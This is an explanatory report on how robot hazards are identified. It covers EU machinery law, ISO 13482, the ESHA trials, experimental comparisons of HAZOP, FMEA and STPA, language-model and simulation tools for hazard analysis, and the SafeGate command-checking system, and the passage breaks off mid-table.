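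According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment moves machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves detailed requirements to the law for each sector. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, write that the European Commission has until August 2028 to transfer the AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. They fear a gap in protection until then, and give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. Manufacturers can voluntarily follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

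Their concern about the AI safeguards is reasonable, but the manufacturer must assess a machine's risks with or without the transfer. The colleague behind the boxes is also a foreseeable hazard under the machinery rules. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the amendment's machinery provisions also apply in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the region's post-Brexit arrangement.

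### Does anyone have to search for non-mission interactions?

All of these standards and laws require manufacturers to foresee some "non-mission interactions", but none uses that term or prescribes a separate search for them. ISO 13482 comes closest among the standards because its prompts include animals and unexpected surfaces, and the Machinery Regulation comes closest among the laws because of its detection requirement.

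Dogramadzi and colleagues wanted future versions of ISO 13482 to make an environmental assessment part of the preliminary hazard analysis for any robot. The 2024 draft has no clause or annex devoted to such an assessment. It does have an annex with examples of "operational spaces", the areas in which a robot may move, but defining those areas does not identify the people and objects already in them.

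Manufacturers may still have a legal reason to do the survey. If a café robot injures a toddler, the UK test is what a competent engineer could have foreseen and what it was reasonably practicable to do. Watching customers in a café for a day costs very little compared with developing a robot, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the expense was disproportionate.

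## How well do the methods perform when tested?

Few researchers have tried to measure whether any method finds most of the hazards. It is much harder for a manufacturer to show this than to show that its team held a HAZOP or surveyed a site. Suokas (1988) wrote in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* that people often criticised safety analyses as incomplete, but that too few scientists had evaluated the methods to support the criticism. There is more evidence now, but it comes mostly from hospitals, chemical plants and a student experiment, and very little of it concerns robots.

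### What a fair test needs

The obvious measure is coverage, the share of the hazards that matter which a study finds:

coverage = hazards found ÷ hazards that exist

If a café has 50 hazards that matter and a team finds 30 of them, its coverage is 60 per cent. In practice nobody knows the true total, so testers divide by the number of hazards on a reference list. A list that is too short makes the method look better than it is. If the list has only 40 of the hazards, including the team's 30, the same work scores 75 per cent.

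In a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas tested HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis against three kinds of reference:

- other analysts, who independently studied the same object with the same method;
- other methods of safety analysis;
- actual accidents.

Two analysts, or two methods, can agree because they overlooked the same hazards, and accident records include only what has already gone wrong. Suokas also used the number of accidents and days of absence from work to judge how much the differences mattered. This is sensible because coverage ignores severity, so a team that finds 29 minor hazards but misses the one fatal hazard still has a coverage of 97 per cent.

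Both methods produced a lot of useful information but missed some contributors to accidents. Suokas partly blamed the search procedures, which are closer to rules of thumb than to an algorithm. Two competent people can follow the same procedure and produce different lists of hazards.

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, set the more modest requirement that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. ESHA's categories could help analysts do this even if the lists under them are incomplete.

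To compare two methods fairly, testers need several independent teams for each, since one team's result may depend on a single observant member. The teams should have similar experience, the same information about the system and the same amount of time. Someone who does not know which method produced each list should then compare the lists with the reference, because deciding whether "obstruction in the aisle" counts as finding the guide dog requires judgement.

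### The ESHA trials

The Bristol team's trials of ESHA, its survey of the robot's surroundings, met few of these conditions.

| Trial | Participants | Extent | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot waiter, September 2011 | Four people at a project workshop | Less than two hours | Needed the authors' help, and left one column unused |
| Search-and-rescue robot, September 2011 | A tutorial group with no earlier training in hazard analysis | One workshop session | No experience of rescue work |
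| Care-home guide robot, 2012 | One master's student, with some group sessions | A list of features and a partial set of worksheets | Brainstorming, with no visit to a care home |
| Later workshops, including one in 2020 | Mostly robotics researchers and students | Small or partial problems | Only anecdotal and verbal feedback |

#### The robot waiter

The 2011 workshop was part of INTRO, a European project that trained young robotics researchers. Dogramadzi and colleagues describe it as the first trial with participants other than themselves. In the published sample, which has rows for the floor and a doorstep, the group wrote that the robot could slip on liquid or broken glass and fall over, lose track of its position, or topple at the doorstep and hit people.

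The earlier SHARD sessions had largely excluded the hazards in these entries by assuming, for example, that the floor was flat and spills were cleaned up promptly. Asking about the surroundings seems to have brought the hazards back. But the participants were also new, and a new group using SHARD might have questioned the same assumptions. The published sample does not mention a child or an animal.

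Dogramadzi and colleagues call the analysis effective because the group discussed many scenarios and produced numerous safety requirements. They do not say how many, or compare the number with the results of the SHARD sessions. The comparison would have been unfair to ESHA, because the authors had held six sessions with SHARD and the newcomers had less than two hours with ESHA.

The participants found the worksheet's column for failure details hard to fill in and ignored it, and the authors had to explain that "interaction details" referred to normal operation. One of the workshop's two sessions became "a little chaotic", which increased the chance of overlooking part of the analysis. The authors decided that the guidelines should tell analysts to finish each row before starting another.

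#### The search-and-rescue robot

The other group listed rubble, smoke, cracks and exposed electrical cables. Under "burning rooms", they wrote that the robot should detect people but left the remaining columns blank. Their notes stop at surface obstacles, before the headings for volumetric obstacles and agents. The gap is serious for a robot that looks for trapped people, although the group might have filled it with more time.

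Participants said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed, but none of the researchers or supervisors knew enough about rescue work to judge whether the list was any good. A firefighter could probably have assessed it quickly.

#### The guide robot and later workshops

The care-home study was the most extensive application of ESHA when Dogramadzi and colleagues published their paper. They thought the study could be done without specialists because most people have good experience of domestic settings. That reasoning is doubtful for a care home, where a night nurse would know, unlike most robotics students, that some residents wander the corridors.

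The team tried many applications at a shallow level to see early on whether the categories were useful. It planned to follow these with one complete analysis to test the claim that ESHA can find all reasonably foreseeable hazards in a given environment. Seven years later, Harper and Caleb-Solly still described the applications as small or partial. They had since tried the method at workshops for the SOCRATES project and at the 2020 European Robotics Forum. Responses were generally positive, but few of the participants worked in safety assurance.

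Neither paper reports a control group or compares the number of hazards found with the number found using another method. The trials show that people can use ESHA with some help, and that it leads them to write about floors, doorsteps and staircases. They therefore cannot show whether the same people would have found fewer hazards using SHARD, or by discussing the café for two hours without a set method.

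Developers in this field often test their own methods in small trials. In the *EHAZOP* (2024) trial on ethical hazards, the authors were the only participants. They asked whether the method identified a range of appropriate hazards, suited a group discussion and could extend to other systems. None of these questions required comparing the method with anything else.

### STPA, FMEA and fault trees in a student experiment

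STPA, which examines control actions, has been tested more rigorously. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared it with fault tree analysis and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list how each component can fail. They knew of no earlier controlled experiment comparing the three.

Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart took part, in three randomly assigned groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system, so differences between the groups would partly cancel out.

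| System | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Group A | Group C | Group B |

The students received two hours of training in each method and then had up to two hours for the task. They did not know the researchers' hypotheses. The researchers counted the software safety requirements in each group's report, sorted them into types and recorded the time taken. These are the averages over the three systems.

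| | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of all reported types of requirement | 40.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA did best on both measures but took the longest. The differences in the first row were statistically significant, though each average comes from only three group reports. In questionnaires, the students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

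#### What the scores measure

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall" and define it as the number of requirements a method produced divided by the total that all three methods produced. That total includes only requirements the students found, so a requirement that every group missed does not lower any method's recall.

The three averages also add up to exactly 100 per cent. If two groups had found the same requirement, it would have counted towards both of their scores but only once in the total, so the sum would have been higher. It is hard to believe that no two methods ever led to the same requirement for a train door, so it seems more likely that the researchers added the lists together without removing duplicates. In that case, "recall" measures only the length of each list relative to the others.

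On either explanation, the experiment does not support Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything older methods find. If STPA had done so here, its recall against a list without duplicates would have been 100 per cent.

Much of STPA's lead over FMEA comes from the extra time its groups took. STPA produced 36 per cent more requirements by this measure, but only about 10 per cent more per minute. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so the limit may have stopped them before they had finished.

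The second row may also favour STPA slightly, because the researchers took some of their types from a classification of control flaws by Leveson, who developed STPA. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident or hazard that the analyst already knows about, so it was at a disadvantage in a comparison of how many requirements each method found.

For robots, the most useful result is probably that beginners could learn STPA in two hours and produce more with it than with FMEA. The experiment gives little indication of how well STPA finds non-mission hazards, because the students worked from functional and design documents and nobody checked their lists against what happens around a real train.

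### Two teams in a London clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, provide better evidence on how much two teams' lists overlap. They studied a north London service where pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding, and too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke.

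Two teams each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One team used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the task and asks what would happen if each step went wrong. The other used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare, and also rated the risks and decided which needed further analysis. Both teams had the same facilitators and the same hierarchical task analysis, the type of task list that the Bristol team used for its robot waiter.

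| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other team's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other team's list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other team's list | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ because one team sometimes split a risk that the other recorded as a single item. Two of the researchers compared the lists independently and at first agreed only moderately on which items matched. They added the "partly" category and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

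More than half of the risks on the HFMEA list were missing from the SWIFT list, and vice versa. The HFMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven of them, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

The comparison can't show how much of this difference came from the methods. The HFMEA team had nearly three times as long, and only one team used each method, so differences between the teams could also have affected the results. Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same hospital process. The groups drew similar maps of the process but identified few of the same risks, so different people can produce different lists even with the same method.

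### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

The overlap between two lists can also help estimate how many hazards are missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release some fish, then check what proportion of a later catch is marked.

These numbers are an illustration. Team A and Team B study a café robot separately. Team A finds 30 hazards, Team B finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. Team B therefore found half of Team A's hazards. If Team B was equally good at finding all the others, it found half of everything, and its 25 hazards are half of a total of 50:

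estimated total = 30 × 25 ÷ 15 = 50

Together the teams found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different hazards. Their estimated coverage is 40 ÷ 50 = 80 per cent, so they probably missed about ten.

Potts and colleagues used a refined version of this formula for the clinic, counting each partial match as half a match, and estimated a total of 190 risks. The two teams' lists together contained about 110 different risks, or about 58 per cent of the estimated total. Neither team alone had found more than 40 per cent.

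#### When both teams have the same blind spot

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose that both teams worked from the robot's task list, and that the café has another 20 hazards that nobody would think of from that list, such as the guide dog and the hole in the floor. The teams still find 30 and 25 hazards with 15 in common, so the formula still gives 50. The true total is 70, so the teams found 40 ÷ 70 = 57 per cent of the hazards.

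The estimate can be just as wrong without a complete blind spot, if some hazards are simply much easier to think of than others.

| | Hazards that exist | Found by Team A | Found by Team B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious hazards | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Obscure hazards | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

In this café, Team B finds a quarter of the obscure hazards, including a quarter of those that Team A found. The teams are independent, but both find all the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total. The formula again gives 50, when the true total is 70.

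The estimate can also be too high if teams look for hazards in different parts of the system. Stefanakos and colleagues, for example, used SHARD for the mammography robot and STPA for the people around it. Those two lists would probably share few hazards, so an estimate based on their overlap would be far too high.

#### The clinic's blind spot

The clinic teams did have a blind spot in common. Potts and colleagues compared both lists with earlier investigations of incidents, staff interviews and the minutes of the service's governance board. Several subjects from these sources were largely or completely absent from the workshops:

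- communication with general practitioners and other services;
- whether the rooms were suitable for a clinic;
- the choice and checking of the machines that measure clotting;
- hygiene and needle safety, although staff took blood samples;
- differences between a patient's electronic record and the paper record the patient carried.

The researchers traced the main problem to the task analysis, which covered only what the service directly controlled. The earlier investigations had strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. The HFMEA team raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise.

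This closely resembles the Bristol team's argument about the robot waiter, but it is better evidence because the researchers could name what both teams had missed. Needle safety in a clinic is roughly like the guide dog in a café. Everyone on the teams would have recognised the hazard, but no step in the task list prompted them to write it down. The estimate of 190 is therefore probably too low for the service as a whole.

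The participants did not notice the gap. Nine out of ten thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. This is a good reason to give little weight to the positive feedback from the ESHA workshops, or to any study that judges a method by asking people who just used it.

Potts and colleagues recommend that teams record issues that seem out of scope and regularly review whether the scope should change. This takes almost no effort. A better remedy for testing is to give the teams different starting points, such as a task list for one and a site visit for the other, and then check both teams' hazard lists against incident records.

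### Comparing hazard studies with accidents

Incident records are useful because they do not depend on what a team can imagine. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They then judged which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis, and the management oversight and risk tree would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant.

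| Part of the system | Share of contributing factors identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| People | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| Overall | 55% |

The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnosis of the process state. These scores are for the four methods combined, so they do not show how well HAZOP did on its own.

The scores also come from the evaluators' judgement, and no team carried out the analyses. Someone who knows that a valve jammed may easily believe that a HAZOP team would have thought of it, so the true figures could be lower. The pattern is more convincing than the exact numbers. The methods did best on equipment, which a plant's drawings show, and worse on the people and organisation around it. A café robot has much more contact with untrained people than a chemical plant does, so an equipment-based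 study of the robot could easily score below 55 per cent.

#### Missed doses in two hospitals

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the results of real FMEA studies with three years of incident reports. Teams at two English hospitals had used FMEA to examine how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. The researchers found 22 reported incidents within the scope of the studies, and the teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59 per cent. With so few incidents, this figure is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval about 39 to 77 per cent).

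Seven of the nine incidents that the teams had not anticipated were missed doses, the most frequently reported failure. The other two were prescriptions for the wrong route (the way the drug enters the body). A doctor who reviewed the results also pointed out that the teams had left out failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age.

A missed dose is a fairly obvious hazard within the task. A SHARD analyst who applied the guide word "omission" to the step "give the drug" would have recorded it with little thought. Guide words can therefore be a real help in finding hazards within a task, though they help less with hazards outside it.

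Incident reports are also an imperfect reference. Staff do not report everything, and a new type of robot has no records. Where records do exist, a serious event that happens once in 20 years will probably be missing from three years of them.

#### Repeated HAZOPs

Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports much higher agreement between teams. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit. About 80 per cent of their findings overlapped, and each team missed 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy has a commercial interest in the method, and its account gives no supporting data or details of the sites. But experienced teams with good drawings of a familiar kind of plant may well agree more than pharmacists trying a method for the first time.

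If the teams were independent, both would have missed only about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the major scenarios. The consultancy's experience suggests this figure is too optimistic for most plants. It reports that 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen outside routine operation, and more than 80 per cent of the HAZOPs it has audited did not properly cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance. Two teams that both left out start-up could agree almost perfectly and still miss most of the major accidents.

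Robots have similar periods outside their normal work, such as charging, cleaning and repair, and two teams could easily both leave these out.

Computer programs have the same problem when they work from an incomplete description. *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction* (1985) compared fault trees built by a program with a HAZOP. The program identified some causes more accurately but missed some deviations, mainly because its component models were incomplete. The researchers concluded that engineers still needed detailed manual analyses.

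### Testing the methods on a robot

No controlled comparison of these methods on a robot seems to exist, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The closest is probably the robotic walking frame study, which compared HAZOP-UML with a workshop but did not give the two analyses equal time or use several teams.

A café would be a cheap place to run a proper test. Beforehand, people not taking part in the test would compile the reference list of hazards. They could watch the café for several weeks, interview the staff and drive a robot around the room by remote control, as Ng and colleagues did at the Singapore university. The organisers could also plant a few hazards, such as a loose tile, so they would know part of the answer for certain.

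Suppose 12 teams of four people then each worked for six hours. Four teams would use SHARD, four would use ESHA, and four would discuss the robot without any method. This would take 12 × 4 × 6 = 288 hours of participants' time, or 36 working days. The unguided teams would show how much open discussion achieves by itself.

The organisers would have to decide which teams visit the café. ESHA is supposed to include a survey of the site, but if only the ESHA teams went, their success might be due entirely to the visit and not to the categories. Sending all 12 teams would test the categories, while sending none would be closer to how the care-home student worked.

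They should also score mission and non-mission hazards separately. ESHA is not meant to find faults inside the robot, so a single total could hide a large advantage on non-mission hazards. The unguided teams' score would help explain any advantage. If the ESHA teams found 60 per cent of the non-mission hazards, the SHARD teams 30 per cent and the unguided teams 55 per cent, most of ESHA's lead over SHARD would come from not tying the discussion to the task, rather than from its categories.

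## Can language models and simulation find what analysts miss?

A hazard study can miss the guide dog because nobody on the team thought of it, or the child on the wet floor because nobody had time to examine every pair of features. Software might help with both problems. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, can quickly list hundreds of things that people bring into cafés, and a simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight.

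### Drafting, suggesting and reviewing

Engineers can use a language model at three stages of a hazard study:

- To draft the worksheet, they give the model a description of the system and a set of guide words, and it fills in the deviations, causes, consequences and safeguards.
- To look for causes, an analyst enters one deviation and asks what might lead to it. Diemert (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tried this with ChatGPT and called it co-hazard analysis.
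- To review a study, analysts finish their own table first, then ask the model for anything they left out.

Asking a language model to "list hazards" works badly. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that the output often has an inconsistent structure. Newer tools therefore split the work into steps. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used a series of prompts with worked examples for a HAZOP of a portable water production system.

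Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, go further with a tool for STPA, the analysis of control actions. An ordinary program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action. The language model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. For a café robot whose computer gives five commands, the four kinds of unsafe control action produce 20 slots. As in any STPA, though, the slot for "move forward" can be filled without mentioning a hazard such as a dog.

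### How well the models have done

Most of the tests concern products, industrial plants and cars, not robots. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked safety professionals to grade a model's risk assessments of household goods (*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*). Lee, Park and colleagues had models produce entire HAZOP worksheets (*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, 2026). Wu, Wang and colleagues tested newer language models on cars (*SAFARI*, 2026).

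| Test | Models | Task | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5, in November 2023 | List failures and fill in an FMEA table for six products | Ratings by 13 professionals |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Gemini | Write a HAZOP worksheet from a piping and instrumentation diagram | An expert's worksheet |
| Tetteh and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 | Apply STPA to an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system | Keywords for 21 principles of good analysis |
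| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six others | Describe the hazard and grade the risk in 1,000 driving scenarios | Certified engineers' analyses |

All four models in the HAZOP test scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. The rest described events that would not happen. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37 per cent were valid, an engineer would have to pick out about 13 valid scenarios from the other 21. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, although machine designers are supposed to prefer changes to the design.

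Collier and colleagues got better results for listing failures. The professionals rated the list's completeness as good or better in 79 per cent of assessments, but 70 per cent of their ratings for the likelihood scores were only poor or fair. The list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, a critical part that needs regular inspection. One suggestion was to keep fire extinguishers wherever people use dry-erase markers. When the researchers gave the same prompts to three other chatbots, each covered a somewhat different set of failures. Combining several lists should therefore improve coverage, but merging them by hand took a lot of work.

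The number of entries also depends on the model. In tests by Tetteh and colleagues, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The tests had no expert list for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these were real or what both models missed. The researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of their tool's own principles whose keywords appear in the output, not the share of hazards found.

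*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several other tests. In one, 64 per cent of the model's responses contained something useful. In another, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. A third, *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026), found that performance varied significantly between categories of hazard.

#### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from older models. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues is the best check on whether newer models still have the same problems. Every case in it involves the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it should not, in different traffic and weather. The models had to identify the people at risk, explain how the malfunction could lead to an accident, and rate exposure, severity and controllability. These three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which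 sets how strict the safety requirements must be.

With worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. The best score for the causal explanation was only 0.20, although Wu and colleagues describe the models' explanations as often plausible. Another language model assigned these scores, which correlated strongly with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

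The models were also poor at grading risk. Their highest score for the integrity level was 0.26 on a measure that gives each level equal weight. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of cases they wrongly graded as needing no special safety requirements, a dangerous error, from 15 to 41 per cent. Two engineers reviewing the reference answers had agreed on about 90 per cent of them.

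Some evidence suggests that stronger models help with other parts of the work. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design for problems such as unrecorded model calls. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together identified all eight issues on the researchers' list, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together identified three. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models in any of these tests, and both already have successors.

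None of the tests scored non-mission hazards separately. The high score for people at risk is weak evidence that models can find such hazards, because each driving scenario already named the other road user. A model would probably suggest children, pets and wet floors for a café, since ordinary writing often mentions them. It might do worse on local details, such as the residents who wander the corridors of one care home at night. Researchers could check this with little effort by asking several models to list the hazards in a real café and comparing their lists with the staff's.

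### The competence shadow

Suppose a model drafts 40 plausible hazards for a café robot but leaves out the cleaner who works after closing time. An engineer checks all 40, corrects a few and signs the study. Siddique argues that the engineer might have found more hazards by working alone, even if everything in the draft was correct. The paper calls this narrowing of human thought the competence shadow and attributes it to four mechanisms:

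- **Scope framing:** the draft's categories influence what the engineer regards as a hazard.
- **Attention:** checking 40 rows is a clear task with visible progress, so it takes time away from the open-ended search for a forty-first.
- **Confidence:** an engineer who thinks of something absent from the draft may doubt it and leave it out.
- **Time:** managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule.

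The theory has a simple formula. If the model finds a share *a* of the hazards and the engineer alone would find a share *h*, then

coverage = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*

where *s* is the fraction of the engineer's ability that survives the four effects. Siddique supposes that the model finds 65 per cent and the engineer 85 per cent. With no shadow, *s* is 1 and together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 = 95 per cent. The paper then multiplies *s* by an assumed factor for each mechanism.

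| Mechanism added | Assumed factor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95% |
| Scope framing | 0.8 | 89% |
| Attention | 0.3 | 72% |
| Confidence | 0.7 | 70% |
| Time | 0.6 | 68% |

The final figure is 17 percentage points lower than the engineer would achieve alone. Siddique also calculates results for three other ways of working. Limiting the model to formatting and similar chores gives 84 per cent, and merging separate human and AI analyses gives 88 per cent. The best result, 90 per cent, comes from an engineer who completes an analysis first and then asks the model to look for gaps.

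#### What supports the theory

Siddique says that the numbers are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The percentages are therefore consequences of the assumptions rather than measurements of how engineers perform. The attention factor accounts for most of the reduction, and it assumes that an engineer with 30 per cent of the time finds 30 per cent as many hazards. That is probably too pessimistic, because people tend to think of the easier hazards early in a session.

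Some of the calculations also have problems. Siddique says the model would need to find at least 74 per cent of the hazards for the draft-first method to match the engineer alone, but the paper's formula gives about 84 per cent. The figure for separate analyses assumes three human analysts, while the draft-first figure assumes one reviewer. With one analyst, the formula for separate analyses gives 84 per cent, which is less than that analyst would find alone. This is impossible because merging a second list with the first can only add hazards.

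The empirical support for scope framing comes from other kinds of work. Siddique cites research on overreliance on automated systems and a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The London clinic study, in which both teams left out needle safety because of their shared task analysis, makes scope framing more believable. But that study involved no AI, so a task list or a standard's annex can also lead analysts to miss hazards.

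#### The case for using the models

Comparing AI with a diligent engineer is unfair if no engineer would otherwise do the study. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that developers of products with machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards at all. For a small robotics company with no safety staff, a flawed AI draft that prompts someone to consider the cleaner is better than no study.

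There is also some evidence that people and models can work well together. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA of an emergency brake and an electricity management system. They found that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention, but concluded that with careful design it might outperform human experts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports high accuracy when models completed STPA tasks on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. However, completing a task within an existing analysis is easier than noticing that the analysis omits something, such as a guide dog.

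Siddique does not oppose AI assistance, and two of the paper's four arrangements did better than the engineer alone. The practical disagreement is mostly about whether the analyst or the model should list hazards first. Even without measurements, it seems sensible for analysts to write their own list before they open the model's. This takes no longer than the study they would do anyway, and it leaves a record of what the model added.

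### Searching a simulation for accidents

A written list can include "worker reaches round the fence", but whether the worker's arm is long enough to touch the robot depends on the geometry. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, proposed checking such cases by putting a virtual worker into a simulated factory cell and rewarding it for getting into danger. They developed the idea in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021).

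The program searches through sequences of human actions. In the later version, the virtual worker has six walking motions, including standing still, and six upper-body positions, which make 36 combinations. A sequence has eight actions, each lasting a fifth of a second, so there are 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences. At every step, the program also checks whether the worker's arm could reach the robot, including around a barrier.

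The program cannot try every sequence, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search. It runs a sequence, scores how dangerous the result was, and more often retries the beginnings of high-scoring sequences while still exploring new ones. A sequence counts as unsafe if the worker touches the robot while it is moving fast enough that the estimated force could exceed the ISO/TS 15066 limit for that part of the body. In the 2020 version, the user defined what was unsafe, and the example was any contact with a moving robot.

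#### Six workplaces with planted flaws

Huck and colleagues tested the later version on six simulated workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw. People who had not developed the method designed the workplaces, so that the hazards would not be too easy for it to find. In one, a pressure-sensitive mat stopped the robot when someone stood in front of the cell, but a worker could walk round the mat and reach in from the side. In another, two robots each had their own scanner, so a worker who entered one robot's zone could reach the other while it was still moving.

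Each workplace had ten runs with the guided search and ten with random actions. The guided search missed the flaw in one of its 60 runs, while the random search missed it in seven. The guided search's miss happened at the mat, where it converged on a collision too gentle to count as unsafe and kept returning to it. The guided search was also faster, averaging 69 attempts for the two robots, compared with 174 for the random search.

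These are good results for finding one flaw that the simulator could reproduce, but they do not measure how many of a real workplace's hazards the method would find. Huck and colleagues deliberately left out component failures, which other methods cover, and they say the search cannot yet properly handle several hazards in one workplace. The search can also raise false alarms, for example when the robot is moving away from the worker at the moment of contact, so a person has to replay each sequence and judge whether it is realistic.

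#### What is missing from the simulator

The same search in a simulated café would find the guide dog hazard only if someone had included a dog in the model and specified how it could move. The definition of harm would also have to include a blind customer falling over. A spilt drink or a blocked fire exit involves no collision with the robot, so the program would class both as safe. The sequences are also too short to include a cleaner arriving after closing time. Eight actions last 1.6 seconds, in which the virtual worker can walk about 2.5 metres.

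A simulator could be much more useful for finding hazardous combinations of conditions. If engineers include a wet floor and a child who can run, the search can find that the robot stops too late when both are present, even if nobody thought to combine them. An ESHA survey could supply the features, and the computer could then work through pairs that would take a team many hours to discuss. The engineers would still have to model how the robot's wheels slide on water, or the result would be wrong.

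### Hazard analysis by the robot itself

In 2014, Dogramadzi and colleagues suggested that a robot should continue the hazard analysis while in use. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that does part of this for robots that use a language model to turn ordinary spoken or written commands into code. SafeGate checks each command before the robot acts.

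SafeGate gives a language model the command, descriptions of the scene and the robot's capabilities, and what is known about the user. The model then looks for hazards in 12 cells, which combine three levels (task, environment and user) with four categories that Obi and colleagues adapted from ISO 13482 and ISO 12100. The examples here are illustrations for the command "take this tea to the girl by the window".

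| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Tea can scald | The robot may startle the person it serves | The arm may not keep a full cup level | The tea stays hot after the robot leaves |
| Environment | A dog is lying in the aisle | A narrow aisle brings the robot uncomfortably close to people | The scanner may not detect a glass door | A toddler can reach the cup on the table |
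| User | The girl may be too young for a hot drink | She may be afraid of robots | She may not understand the robot's question | She may hand the cup to her little brother |

The model must record unknown facts about the user, such as the girl's age, instead of assuming they are harmless. SafeGate then checks each hazard against a library of human-written templates and applies fixed rules. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. If critical information is missing, it asks the user. If a hazard has no template, it refuses to go ahead until somebody adds one. Otherwise it authorises the command with a "contract", a list of conditions that must hold during the task and conditions that make the robot stop.

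SafeGate is more cautious than the 2014 proposal because it hands unfamiliar cases to a person instead of leaving the robot to investigate them.

#### Results for SafeGate

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two other safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models that classified the commands directly. All three safety systems used GPT-4o. The benchmark had 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some too ambiguous to judge without more information.

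| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
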